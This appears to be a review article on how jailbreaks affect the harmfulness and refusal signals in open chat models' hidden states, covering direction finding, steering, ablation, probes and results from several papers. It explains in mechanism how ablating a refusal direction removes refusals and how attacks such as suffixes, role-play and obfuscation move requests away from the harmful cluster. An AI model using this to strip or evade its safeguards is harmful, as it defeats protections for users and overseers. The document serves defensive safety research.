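# Do jailbreaks change a model's internal sense of harm, and can safety training on activations cope if they do?

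## What are the harmfulness signal, the refusal signal and a jailbreak?

Companies that build large language models train them to decline requests for help with serious harm, such as making weapons or breaking into computers. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer such a request anyway. Since about 2024, researchers have traced refusals to patterns in the numbers a model computes while it reads a prompt, and some have built safety training that acts on those patterns as well as on the words the model writes. How well such training withstands a jailbreak depends on whether the jailbreak weakens only the pattern that leads to a refusal or also the pattern that marks the request as harmful. Nearly all the evidence comes from open-weight chat models, whose internals anyone can record, and most of it comes from models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters.

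### Hidden states and two places to read them

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta used in much of this research, has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers. The vector for one token after one layer is called a hidden state, or activation.

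Each layer adds something to the hidden state and passes on the sum. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, write the update as

$$h_t^{l} = h_t^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{l} + \mathrm{MLP}^{l}$$

where $h_t^l$ is the hidden state of token $t$ after layer $l$. The attention term brings in information from the token itself and the tokens before it. The other term, a multi-layer perceptron, transforms each token's vector separately. The running sum across layers is the residual stream.

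Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so its hidden state can carry information about the text up to that point but nothing after it. At the first word of a request, the hidden state therefore carries almost no information about what the user wants, but by the last word it can carry all of it.

Software also wraps the request in a chat template before it reaches a chat model. The template is a fixed set of tokens that mark the start and end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. There are two natural places to take a reading. The last instruction token is the final token of the user's request. The last template token, which papers usually call the post-instruction token, is the final token before the model starts its answer. At both positions, the model has processed the whole request. The few template tokens between them (five in Llama-3.1) are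 the same for every prompt, so it would be reasonable to expect the two readings to agree. For some years, most researchers looked only at the last template token.

### Directions and scores

The standard way to find a concept in hidden states is the difference of means. A researcher takes a set of harmful requests $D_+$ and a set of harmless ones $D_-$, records the hidden state of each at the same layer and token position, averages each set and subtracts:

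$$v = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{x \in D_+} h(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{x \in D_-} h(x)$$

The result is an arrow from the average harmless request to the average harmful one. Dividing it by its length gives a unit vector $\hat v$. To score a new prompt, the researcher asks how far its hidden state points along the arrow, and there are two common measures, the projection and the cosine similarity:

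$$\mathrm{proj}(h) = h \cdot \hat v \qquad\qquad \cos(h, v) = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The projection grows with the length of the hidden state, whereas cosine similarity measures only the angle between the hidden state and the direction, from 1 (same direction) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite). In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random vectors are almost always close to perpendicular, so even modest values can be meaningful. On Llama-2, Zhao and colleagues found an average cosine similarity with the refusal direction of 0.57 for requests the model refused and −0.14 for requests it accepted.

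Papers differ in how they build a score from these parts. Zhao and colleagues take a hidden state's similarity to the average harmful request, subtract its similarity to the average harmless one, and average the result over all layers. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) average over every token of the request instead of using only the last. They report how much of the harmful–harmless difference remains after an attack, with a score near 1 if it keeps its strength and near 0 if little is left. Scores from different papers can therefore be compared by sign and rough ranking, but hardly at all by size.

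A probe is an alternative to subtracting averages. It is a simple classifier that learns a weight vector $w$ and a bias $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ is positive for one class of prompt and negative for the other. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) compares the two methods and reports that the probe's direction is often more precise.

Neither method can show that the model makes any use of what the researcher has read off. A probe might pick up a by-product that has no influence on the answer. To test for influence, researchers edit the hidden states while the model runs and watch what happens to its behaviour:

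$$\text{steering: } h' = h + \alpha \hat v \qquad\qquad \text{ablation: } h' = h - (h \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v$$

Steering adds a chosen amount $\alpha$ of the direction to the hidden state. If the behaviour then appears, more of the signal was enough to produce it. Ablation subtracts only the part of the hidden state that lies along $\hat v$, which brings the projection to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. If the behaviour then disappears, it depended on that part. Researchers commonly steer at a single layer but ablate at all layers and tokens, because a later layer could otherwise add the direction back.

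### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied these tools to 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on harmful and harmless instructions, took the difference of means at the template tokens that follow the instruction, and chose one direction per model by its effect on held-out prompts. Ablating that direction stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

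Finding such a direction takes little data. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, follow the public code of Arditi and colleagues and use 32 prompts of each kind. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, note that removing this direction has little effect on most benchmarks. The exception is TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, where Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 61.1 to 52.8.

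The "single direction" of the title is only partly right. Wollschläger and colleagues searched by gradient descent instead of relying on averages, and found several independent directions that control refusal, as well as cones of such directions. Joad and colleagues computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unsafe requests, of requests beyond the model's abilities and of requests too vague to answer. The cosine similarity between these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 would mean they were identical. Steering along any of them had about the same effect on how often the model refused, and the choice of direction mostly changed how it refused. Ablating the safety direction nearly eliminated refusals of unsafe requests, but the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the time on several of the other kinds. For harmful requests, one direction is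 therefore a reasonable summary of whether the model will refuse, though it leaves out much of the mechanism.

The token position is also a convention. Joad and colleagues got the best ablation results for Llama-3-8B from the marker that closes the user's turn, which is the first token after the request, and for Qwen-7B from the last token of the template. Below, "last template token" refers to either position, because both are in the template and come after the request.

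The choice of prompts is a harder problem, because a well-trained model refuses nearly every plainly harmful request and answers nearly every harmless one. The two sets of prompts therefore differ in both harm and refusal, and subtracting their average activations cannot separate the effects of harm and refusal. Some later papers use a different contrast. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), for example, compares prompts the model refused with prompts it did not. The interventions of Arditi and colleagues establish that their direction controls refusal, but not whether the model also holds a separate record that the request is harmful, which might survive when refusal fails.

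Zhao and colleagues looked for that record earlier in the prompt, at the last instruction token. They took the same kind of difference there and called the result the harmfulness direction. It behaves differently enough from the refusal direction that they treat the two as separate concepts. The rest of the argument depends on two quantities based on these directions. The harmfulness signal is how strongly the hidden state at the last instruction token points along the harmfulness direction. The refusal signal is how strongly the hidden state at the last template token points along the refusal direction.

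### The attacks

Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, sort jailbreaks into seven families with many branches. Research on hidden states has worked with a narrower set:

- Optimised suffix: an automated search finds a string of tokens that makes the model more likely to comply when it follows the request.
- Persuasion or rewriting: the attacker, or another model working for the attacker, rephrases the request so that it reads as reasonable or legitimate.
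- Role-play: the request stays in plain view, inside a persona or a fictional scenario.
- Code obfuscation: the attacker disguises the request as a programming task.
- Forced answer opening: the attacker supplies the first words of the model's answer, and the model continues from there (papers call this prefilling).
- Multi-turn: the attacker spreads the request over several messages, each of them harmless in appearance.

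Attackers often combine these. Papers usually measure success by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer under an attack. Another language model often judges the answers. Some papers instead count refusals by searching the answers for stock apologies. The two measures can give different results because a model may neither refuse nor give a harmful answer, for example by rambling or answering a different question. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore record refusal and harmful compliance separately.

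### Training on words and training on hidden states

Ordinary safety training computes its loss, the number that training reduces, on output tokens. For a harmful request $x$ and an example refusal $y$, the loss is $-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, which is small when the model gives a high probability to each successive token of the refusal. Hidden states affect this loss only through the model's output, so a fairly superficial change can reduce it. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of Llama-2-7B with no safety training. The model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the test requests, but to only 2.1% when its answers were forced to begin with a short apology and refusal. A model can therefore look safe after learning little more than how to begin its answers. Activation-level training adds a loss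 computed on the hidden states themselves. The loss in *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) penalises the model when a harmful request scores too low along chosen directions. The loss in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) penalises it when its hidden states on harmful text stay too similar to those of the original model. Training on such a loss changes the model's internal reaction directly, and it can be combined with the ordinary loss, as in *HARC*.

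### An illustration with two axes

Suppose every prompt had just two scores, one for the harmfulness signal and one for the refusal signal, and the model refused whenever the refusal score exceeded 0.4. The numbers below are invented. The last column shows what would happen if training made the model refuse whenever the harmfulness score exceeded 0.4 instead.

| Prompt | Harm score | Refusal score | Original model | With the new rule |
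|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 0.8 | 0.7 | refuses | refuses |
| Same request in role-play | 0.7 | 0.1 | answers | refuses |
| Same request, obfuscated | 0.1 | 0.1 | answers | answers |
| Benign request | 0 | 0 | answers | answers |

Both attacks defeat the original model and lower the refusal score to 0.1, so they look the same if only that score is measured, but their harm scores are very different. Role-play leaves the harm score at 0.7, so the new rule catches it. This is a refusal-only jailbreak, an attack that lowers the refusal signal and leaves the harmfulness signal high. The obfuscated request is a harm-hiding jailbreak, an attack that lowers the harmfulness signal on the prompt, whatever it does to the refusal signal. Its low harm score doesn't trigger the new rule, so the attack succeeds as before.

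Lowering the threshold to 0.05 would catch the obfuscated request in this table, but in practice it would probably also make the model refuse ordinary questions, because the scores of real benign prompts vary around their average instead of all being zero. When the two scores are plotted against each other, the obfuscated request is only 0.14 from the benign one, while the role-play version is 0.71 away. A better rule based on the same two scores cannot do much to separate requests as close as 0.14. A defence would have to detect the harm elsewhere, perhaps in another part of the hidden state or after the model has begun to answer.

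The illustration also assumes that harm and refusal are separate axes in a trained model. If they are, we need to know which real jailbreaks behave like the role-play row and which behave like the obfuscated one, and whether training on activations can still work when the harm score has collapsed.

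## Do models represent harmfulness separately from refusal?

The most direct evidence that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal comes from Zhao and colleagues, who studied three chat models (Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B). They first gave each model requests from AdvBench, a public list of plainly harmful instructions, with and without the chat-template tokens that follow the request. All three models refused less without those tokens, even though the tokens are the same for every prompt.

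| Model | Refusals with the closing template tokens | Refusals without them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100.0% | 85.3% |
| Llama-3 8B | 96.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 98.0% | 81.3% |

Part of the drop may occur because a prompt without its usual ending is unfamiliar to a chat model. The template can't be the whole source of refusal, because every model still refused more than half of the requests without it. But the result suggested that a model might represent the harm by the end of the request and form much of its refusal afterwards, while it processes the template. To check this, Zhao and colleagues compared the hidden states at the two positions.

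### Grouping by harm and grouping by refusal

Harm and refusal nearly always go together on ordinary prompts, so the informative cases are the model's mistakes, when it accepts a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. Zhao and colleagues used SORRY-Bench to find harmful requests that models accept. It sorts harmful requests into 44 classes, and models often answer requests in some of those classes. They took the refused harmless requests from XSTest, a test set whose safe half consists of innocent questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

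At each layer $l$, they averaged the hidden states of refused harmful requests to get one centre, $\mu^l_{\text{refused harmful}}$, and those of accepted harmless requests to get another. They then scored each mistake by which centre it was closer to:

$$s^l(h^l) = \cos(h^l, \mu^l_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h^l, \mu^l_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

A positive score groups the prompt with the refused harmful requests, and a negative score groups it with the accepted harmless ones. A harmful request that the model accepted should score above zero if hidden states group by harm, and below zero if they group by refusal. The predictions are reversed for a harmless request that the model refused.

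In all three models, the mistakes grouped mainly by harm at the last instruction token, but by refusal at the last template token. The grouping by refusal appeared in early layers in Llama-3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama-2. Zhao and colleagues also tested the neighbouring tokens, from just before the end of the request to the end of the template. The last instruction token was the only one where both kinds of mistake fell on the side that matched their actual harm in every model.

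The choice of data slightly weakens the result for harmless requests. The harmless centre included XSTest prompts that the model had accepted, so refused XSTest prompts might lie near it partly because they share the accepted prompts' style. But style can't explain everything, because the refused prompts were closer to the harmful centre at the last template token.

To get a single number per prompt for each signal, Zhao and colleagues averaged the score over all $L$ layers, with separate centres for the two positions:

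$$\Delta_{\text{harmful}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big[\cos(h^l_{\text{inst}}, \mu^{l}_{\text{harmful}}) - \cos(h^l_{\text{inst}}, \mu^{l}_{\text{harmless}})\Big]$$

$$\Delta_{\text{refuse}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big[\cos(h^l_{\text{post}}, \mu^{l}_{\text{refuse}}) - \cos(h^l_{\text{post}}, \mu^{l}_{\text{accept}})\Big]$$

Here "inst" stands for the last instruction token and "post" for the last template token. They call these scores the model's beliefs about harmfulness and refusal, but the scores measure similarity to an average. On Llama-2, the two scores rose and fell together for prompts that the model handled correctly. Harmless requests that it refused had clearly negative harmfulness scores. Many of the harmful requests that it accepted had positive harmfulness scores, but not all did. So the model may accept some harmful requests because it does not represent them as harmful.

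### Steering along each direction

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the models use these signals by adding each direction separately to the hidden states of harmless requests, one layer at a time. Adding the harmfulness direction made Llama-3 refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, with the peak at layer 9. Adding the refusal direction made it refuse 100% at layer 11. Llama-2 and Qwen2 refused far less often with the harmfulness direction than with the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the harmfulness signal influences whether these models refuse, but isn't always enough to make them refuse.

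Both directions cause refusals, so this experiment can't show whether they represent different things. Zhao and colleagues also point out that the average cosine similarity between them is only about 0.1 on Llama-2. This is weaker evidence of a difference than it might seem, because two perpendicular directions, whose cosine is zero, can both control refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of refusal directions with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They built each cone from perpendicular directions, chosen so that any mixture of them with non-negative weights would also control refusal, and checked this by ablating 256 directions sampled from each cone.

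In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) used XSTest prompts to compare a direction for harmful content with a direction for refusing behaviour. The cosine between them was about 0.1 in deep layers, and Kwon at first concluded that refusal depends on a feature separate from harm. Kwon withdrew that claim because the refusal direction had partly picked up alarming words. On XSTest, harm and refusal differ mostly because models refuse innocent questions that contain such words.

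### The reply-inversion test

Distinguishing a harm direction from a refusal direction requires a task in which the two would push the answer opposite ways. Normally they push it the same way, because the more harmful a request is, the more likely the model is to refuse. Zhao and colleagues created such a task by asking, after the request, whether the prompt could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. In this task, recognising harm leads to "Certainly", which usually begins a compliant answer, and "No" means that the request is harmless.

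If a direction represents harm, adding it should push the answer towards "Certainly". If it only makes refusing words more likely, adding it should push the answer towards "No". On Qwen2, the results were as follows:

| Request | Answer without steering | Direction applied | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | "No" | Harmfulness, added | Moves to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | "No" | Refusal, added | Mostly stays at "No" |
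| Harmless | "No" | Refusal, subtracted | Tends to move to "Certainly" |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | Harmfulness, subtracted | Moves to "No" |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | Refusal, subtracted | Mostly stays at "Certainly" |

For a harmless request, adding the harmfulness direction had the same effect as subtracting the refusal direction. If the two directions were versions of one signal, these changes should have had opposite effects. The result makes sense if the harmfulness direction changes whether the model treats the request as harmful and the refusal direction changes how likely it is to produce refusing words. The "No" after adding the refusal direction is weaker evidence, since the model was going to answer "No" anyway.

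The pattern was similar on Llama-3 and with other wordings of the question. On both Qwen2 and Llama-3, the harmful–harmless difference that Zhao and colleagues computed at the last instruction token shifted the answer more effectively than those they computed at other tokens near the end of the prompt.

The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because Zhao and colleagues added the two directions to different tokens. They added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to every token, including the template, because it had almost no effect when restricted to the request. That lack of effect could mean that the refusal direction doesn't influence how the model assesses the request, or that a direction computed at the template does nothing at earlier tokens. They also had to adapt the question to each model, since small models sometimes ignored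 it and responded to the original request. Finally, answering "No" to a yes-or-no question isn't an ordinary refusal, so the test supports a narrow account of the refusal direction, in which it promotes certain words.

Even with those limits, the result is the best causal evidence available that the two signals are different. Zhao and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof and note that it may not carry over to larger models.

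### Training a model to stop refusing

Fine-tuning is another way to test whether the harmfulness signal changes when refusal does. Zhao and colleagues trained a model on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, computing the loss only on the answers. The model began to comply with harmful requests it had not seen in training, but the harmfulness scores of those requests at the last instruction token hardly changed, even with 400 training examples.

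A less noticed result from the same experiment shows that the hidden states at the last template token hold more than the model's final decision to refuse or comply. After fine-tuning, the model accepted both harmless requests and many harmful ones, but the average hidden states of the two groups still differed at that token. Adding this difference to the hidden states of new harmless requests made the model refuse them at high rates, though the effect weakened slightly as the number of training examples grew. If the token recorded only the decision, the two groups should have merged there. It may also hold a tendency to refuse that the training overrode later in the model's processing.

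This fine-tuning was small and narrow, so we can't tell from it whether heavier training, or training aimed at the hidden states, would preserve the harmfulness signal.

### The separation varies with depth and model

Chua and colleagues computed the two directions at every layer from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, so any difference between the directions comes from the token position. On Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine similarity between them peaks around layer 12 and then drops, and the directions are furthest apart in layers 20 to 28 of 32. An attack could therefore lower one signal without the other more easily in that model's late layers than in its middle layers.

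Other models don't follow this profile. On Qwen-2.5-7B the cosine stays between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network, with a modest rise in the middle and a sharper one at the last layer. Chua and colleagues extended the comparison to Mistral, Phi-3 and Gemma-2, and found that the separation between the two prompt directions depends on the model family. They describe Llama and Gemma as the cleanest cases and Mistral and Qwen as more entangled. The description of Qwen is hard to reconcile with cosines below 0.17. Even so, a defence that relies on the separation has to find suitable layers in each model.

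Depth may also explain why steering worked so much better on Llama-3 than on the other two models Zhao and colleagues tested. The harmfulness direction was most effective in Llama-3 at layer 9, close to where the two directions nearly coincide in Llama-3.1. If they also nearly coincide there in Llama-3, some of the 94% refusal rate may come from a refusal component inside the harmfulness direction. The weaker effect on Qwen2 would fit too, if its directions are as far apart as those of Qwen-2.5. This is a conjecture, because the two papers used different versions of the models. Still, it suggests that scores averaged over all layers should be read with some care, because they mix layers where the two directions are nearly the same with layers where they are far apart.

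### Several directions on each side

Speaking of a single harmfulness direction and a single refusal direction simplifies both. The cones already show this for refusal, and Joad and colleagues also found that the directions for their 11 kinds of refusal form clusters. The directions for refusals based on safety or content policy are closer to each other than to those for refusals of requests that are too vague or beyond the model's abilities. They explained the pattern with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. In their account, all kinds of refusal share core features, and each kind also has its own features that shape the style of the answer.

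With sparse autoencoders, researchers can look for harm and refusal without choosing two token positions in advance. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses separate sets of harm features and refusal features in Gemma and Llama models. Several of the refusal features are associated with caution or a need for approval. The harm features tend to respond to particular words. For example, features for risky behaviour are active on "overdosing". This is consistent with models representing harm and refusal separately, but a collection of features for dangerous words falls short of a general concept of harm.

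Zhao and colleagues also found that the harmfulness direction varies more across types of harm than the refusal direction does. They computed both directions for each risk category in CatQA, a set of harmful questions sorted by topic. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those of the other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions.

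The differences matter in practice. In the reply-inversion test, Zhao and colleagues took requests about hate, harassment and violence and subtracted harmfulness directions from several categories, to see how often the answer changed to "No". These were the rates at the best layer:

| Harmfulness direction subtracted | Answers of "No" |
|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 100% |
| Adult content | 100% |
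| Political campaigning | 32% |
| Average over all categories | 52% |

The average direction was therefore about half as effective as the category's own direction. A detector built on one general harmfulness direction may give a harmful request a low score because the training prompts covered that type of harm poorly. The problem may be smaller for Llama-2, where the directions for different categories are more alike than in Llama-3 or Qwen2.

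### Harm or alarming wording?

These findings assume that the harmfulness direction represents harm. Researchers usually compute it from harmful requests, such as those in AdvBench, and ordinary instructions, such as those in Alpaca. The two sets also differ in vocabulary and phrasing, so a direction or probe that picks up the wording would separate them just as well.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that this is what usually happens. They trained probes on the last token's hidden state at the last layer, in Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 models of 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were more than 98% accurate when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. But a simple classifier that counted words and short phrases, with no access to the model, scored between 84% and 100%. The probes also did very badly on new datasets.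 After training on two other sets of harmful prompts, none detected more than 44% of AdvBench requests, and some detected fewer than 2%.

Rates that low are worse than guessing, so the probes must have learned a feature that led them to the wrong label. Sentence form is a plausible explanation. The harmful prompts they trained on were mostly questions, while the Alpaca prompts are mostly commands, as are those in AdvBench.

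In another experiment, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something innocent while keeping its structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. On Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on AdvBench and Alpaca classified 99.5% of the original AdvBench requests correctly but only 20.6% of the innocent versions, flagging the rest as malicious. When GPT-4o rephrased the innocent versions, accuracy rose to 96.0%.

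People on AI safety forums have made the related argument that directions of this kind track register (whether a sentence is a command or a statement) more than danger. In one informal test on matched sentences, changing a command to a statement affected the score far more than changing harmful content to neutral content. This held for a direction built from pairs of refusing and complying phrases, and for one built from 20 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, such as making a bomb and making a candle. But the test averaged hidden states over each sentence's tokens, while Zhao and colleagues used only the last instruction token, so the result may not apply to their harmfulness direction. Wang and colleagues also measured hidden states in a different place, the last layer, where the hidden state mainly serves to predict the next word.

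Kwon tested the same worry on small models and got a more favourable result. Kwon trained a probe on Qwen2.5-1.5B with AdvBench and Alpaca, then ran it on XSTest, where safe and unsafe prompts share the same alarming words. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average score was 0.21 for the safe prompts and 0.49 for the unsafe ones. The AUC was 0.79, meaning a randomly chosen unsafe prompt outscored a randomly chosen safe one 79% of the time (guessing would give 50%). The probe clearly responds to more than alarming words. But it averaged 0.97 on AdvBench-style requests, so a change of phrasing alone cut its score on harmful requests roughly in half. Adding a second source of harmful prompts to the training data made the probe more sensitive, but also raised the share of safe XSTest prompts it wrongly flagged from 12% to 64%.

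Wang and colleagues found false-positive rates of 40% to 80% on the same safe prompts. The two papers used different models, layers and classifiers, and neither tested which of these differences explains the gap. Kwon's jump from 12% to 64% suggests that the choice of training data alone can produce such a gap.

Kwon also separated harm from alarming words more directly, by sorting prompts into four groups of 120 before looking at any results:

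| Type of request | Refusal rate | Average probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with alarming words | 100% | 0.983 |
| Harmful, without them | 100% | 0.982 |
| Harmless, with alarming words | 59% | 0.225 |
| Harmless, without them | 8% | 0.035 |

The harmful requests with and without alarming words all came from AdvBench, so comparing the two groups holds style constant. Alarming words made no difference to the refusals or the probe. They had a small effect on SmolLM2-1.7B, which refuses less readily. It refused 66% of harmful requests with such words and 59% without. Neither comparison rules out that the probe partly detects the AdvBench style.

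The harmless requests with alarming words are another case in which refusal doesn't track the harm score. The model refused 59% of them, yet their average harm score was low. Kwon read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, not at the last instruction token. On a strict version of the two-position account, a probe there should mainly detect refusal and should have scored these prompts much higher. Because it didn't, the difference between the positions is probably a matter of degree.

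The most recent test trained probes on XSTest itself, so that alarming words alone could not reveal which prompts were harmful. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, held out whole groups of prompts together with their matching contrasts and compared each probe with a classifier given only the text. On four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, the probes' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the classifier's. The advantage shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20 on a separate set drawn largely from OR-Bench, a benchmark of prompts that models tend to refuse without good reason. On that set, the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sound harmful. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm.

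In that study, Tsatsos trained the probes on base models, which have not yet had chat training, and applied them unchanged to the chat and reasoning models later built from those base models. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUC on XSTest changed by no more than 0.027. So most of the information that separates unsafe from safe prompts is already in the model before it is trained to refuse. Earlier work has found traces of refusal in base models, but this is still evidence that models represent harm separately from refusal, and it doesn't depend on comparing two token positions.

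This sensitivity to wording makes the effect of jailbreaks especially hard to measure, because most jailbreaks work by changing the wording. If a rewritten request gets a low harmfulness score, the model may no longer represent the harm, or the new phrasing may just be unlike the prompts that defined the direction. Kwon's unsafe XSTest prompts averaged 0.49 with no attack, so without a comparison to harmless prompts written in the same style, a score that low under a jailbreak would not show that the attack had hidden the harm.

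## Do successful jailbreaks move hidden states away from the harmful cluster?

Several teams have compared the hidden states of jailbroken requests with those of ordinary harmful and harmless ones. Most report that successful jailbreaks move a request's hidden state away from the harmful group, and they usually conclude that the model has become less able to recognise the harm. The movement is fairly well established, at least in models whose harmful and harmless groups are clearly separate. That conclusion is less certain, because most of the measurements were taken at tokens where the hidden state also reflects whether the model is about to refuse.

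### Similarity to harmful requests falls

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery's *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026) covers the most types of attack. They collected 352 harmful questions and 26 types of jailbreak, including personas, style rules, optimised suffixes and requests split into pieces. They worked mainly with four models that are easy to jailbreak (Vicuna 7B and 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B) and repeated parts of the analysis on three Llama models that resist most of these attacks.

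To find a harmfulness direction, they had ChatGPT turn each harmful question into a harmless one while keeping most of its words and structure. They then took the mean difference between the two versions' hidden states at the end of the instruction. This pairing makes the direction less likely to reflect style instead of harm. They measured the cosine similarity between this direction and the hidden states of requests under successful jailbreaks.

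For harmful questions with no jailbreak, the similarity rose quickly towards the end of the question. With a jailbreak, it was lower at that point for most models. The drop was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B. The baseline questions had no extra text, so the drop could partly come from the added text itself rather than from the request seeming less harmful.

The size of the drop didn't track how often an attack succeeded. Two of the largest drops came from an attack that hides the request among unrelated writing tasks and one that mixes it with requests for poems. The poem attack succeeded only 33% of the time on Vicuna 13B, while a persona attack with a smaller drop succeeded 97%. Ball and colleagues conclude that lowering the harmfulness signal may not be the only way to jailbreak a model. That may be right, but this comparison is weak evidence for it because they averaged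 the drops over successful examples only. An attack that rarely works could still lower the signal a lot when it does.

### A vector that undoes other jailbreaks

Ball and colleagues also looked for something that different attacks have in common. For each type of jailbreak $j$, they took the same requests with and without the jailbreak and averaged the difference in hidden states:

$$v_j = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\Big[h(\text{jailbreak}_j(x)) - h(x)\Big]$$

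They call the result a jailbreak vector. In the four susceptible models, the vectors for different attacks had average cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.66 with each other. They were less similar to two control vectors, one from translating harmful questions into Italian and one from comparing happy statements with sad ones. In every susceptible model except MPT 7B, the jailbreak vectors also pointed clearly away from the harmfulness direction.

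The vectors also affected behaviour. The researchers took jailbreak prompts that had already succeeded (a 100% success rate) and subtracted a jailbreak vector from the hidden state at every token. On the four susceptible models, this cut the average success rate to 14% or less for every vector, even though most test prompts used a different type of attack from the one that had produced the vector. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left the success rate at 57% to 71%. In a 2024 version of the paper, Ball and colleagues instead added the vectors to plain harmful questions. Qwen then gave harmful answers to between 27% and 93% of the questions, depending on the vector, and to none of them with a random vector.

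Different jailbreaks therefore share some internal effect that matters for their success. To test whether that effect is a lower harmfulness signal, Ball and colleagues removed the part of each jailbreak vector that lay along the harmfulness direction and repeated the subtraction. These were the average success rates that remained:

| Model | Full jailbreak vector | Harmfulness part removed | Random vector |
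|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2% | 48% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2% | 40% | 57% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0% | 30% | 61% |
| MPT 7B | 5% | 7% | 71% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 58% | 80% |

Removing the harmfulness part from the vectors greatly reduced their ability to restore refusals in every model except MPT 7B, although they still worked better than random vectors. In MPT 7B, the removal made almost no difference, so the shared effect there must come from something else. Some of the remaining effect in the other models could still be related to harm, because a single direction may not capture everything a model represents about it.

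### Successful prompts move farther than failed ones

Because Ball and colleagues measured the harmfulness signal only on jailbreaks that had succeeded, they couldn't tell whether a larger shift makes success more likely. In *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, Lin, He and colleagues (2024) compared successful and failed attempts from three automated attacks. GCG searches for a suffix, AutoDAN evolves readable prompts with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR has another language model rewrite the request.

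For each model, they recorded the last layer's hidden state at the last input token for 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts of similar format and length. They reduced these states to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. They then drew a line from the centre of the harmful prompts, $c_r$, to the centre of the harmless ones, $c_a$, and measured how far along it each group of jailbreak prompts lay. Their distances can be converted to a share of the way from the harmful centre (0%) to the harmless centre (100%):

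| Prompts | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B | Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 6% | 1% | 28% |
| GCG, failed | 20% | 17% | 45% |
| GCG, succeeded | 50% | 53% | 48% |
| AutoDAN, failed | 17% | 35% | 41% |
| AutoDAN, succeeded | 49% | 51% | 53% |
| PAIR, failed | 59% | 55% | 61% |
| PAIR, succeeded | 68% | 59% | 64% |

In all nine cases, the attack's successful prompts had moved farther on average than its failed ones. Some of these averages come from very few prompts, because PAIR succeeded on only 6 to 12 of 100 requests and AutoDAN succeeded on only one request with Llama-3 8B.

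The table also shows that how far a prompt moves doesn't determine whether the attack works. In all three models, failed PAIR prompts were closer to the harmless centre than successful GCG and AutoDAN prompts. One possible reason is that Lin and colleagues counted off-topic answers as failures. A rewriting attack can change a request so much that the model answers a different, harmless question.

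The pattern was weaker in Gemma 7B, whose hidden states barely separated harmful from harmless prompts in the first place. In Gemma, successful PAIR prompts had moved slightly less far than failed ones. Vicuna 7B is a more serious exception. Plain harmful requests already lay 58% of the way to the harmless centre, while successful GCG prompts lay only 8% of the way. The suffixes had moved them towards the harmful centre, yet GCG succeeded on 99 of 100 requests. Vicuna's two centres were also much closer together than those of the Llama models, so position on the line between them may be a poor guide to how Vicuna handles harmful requests.

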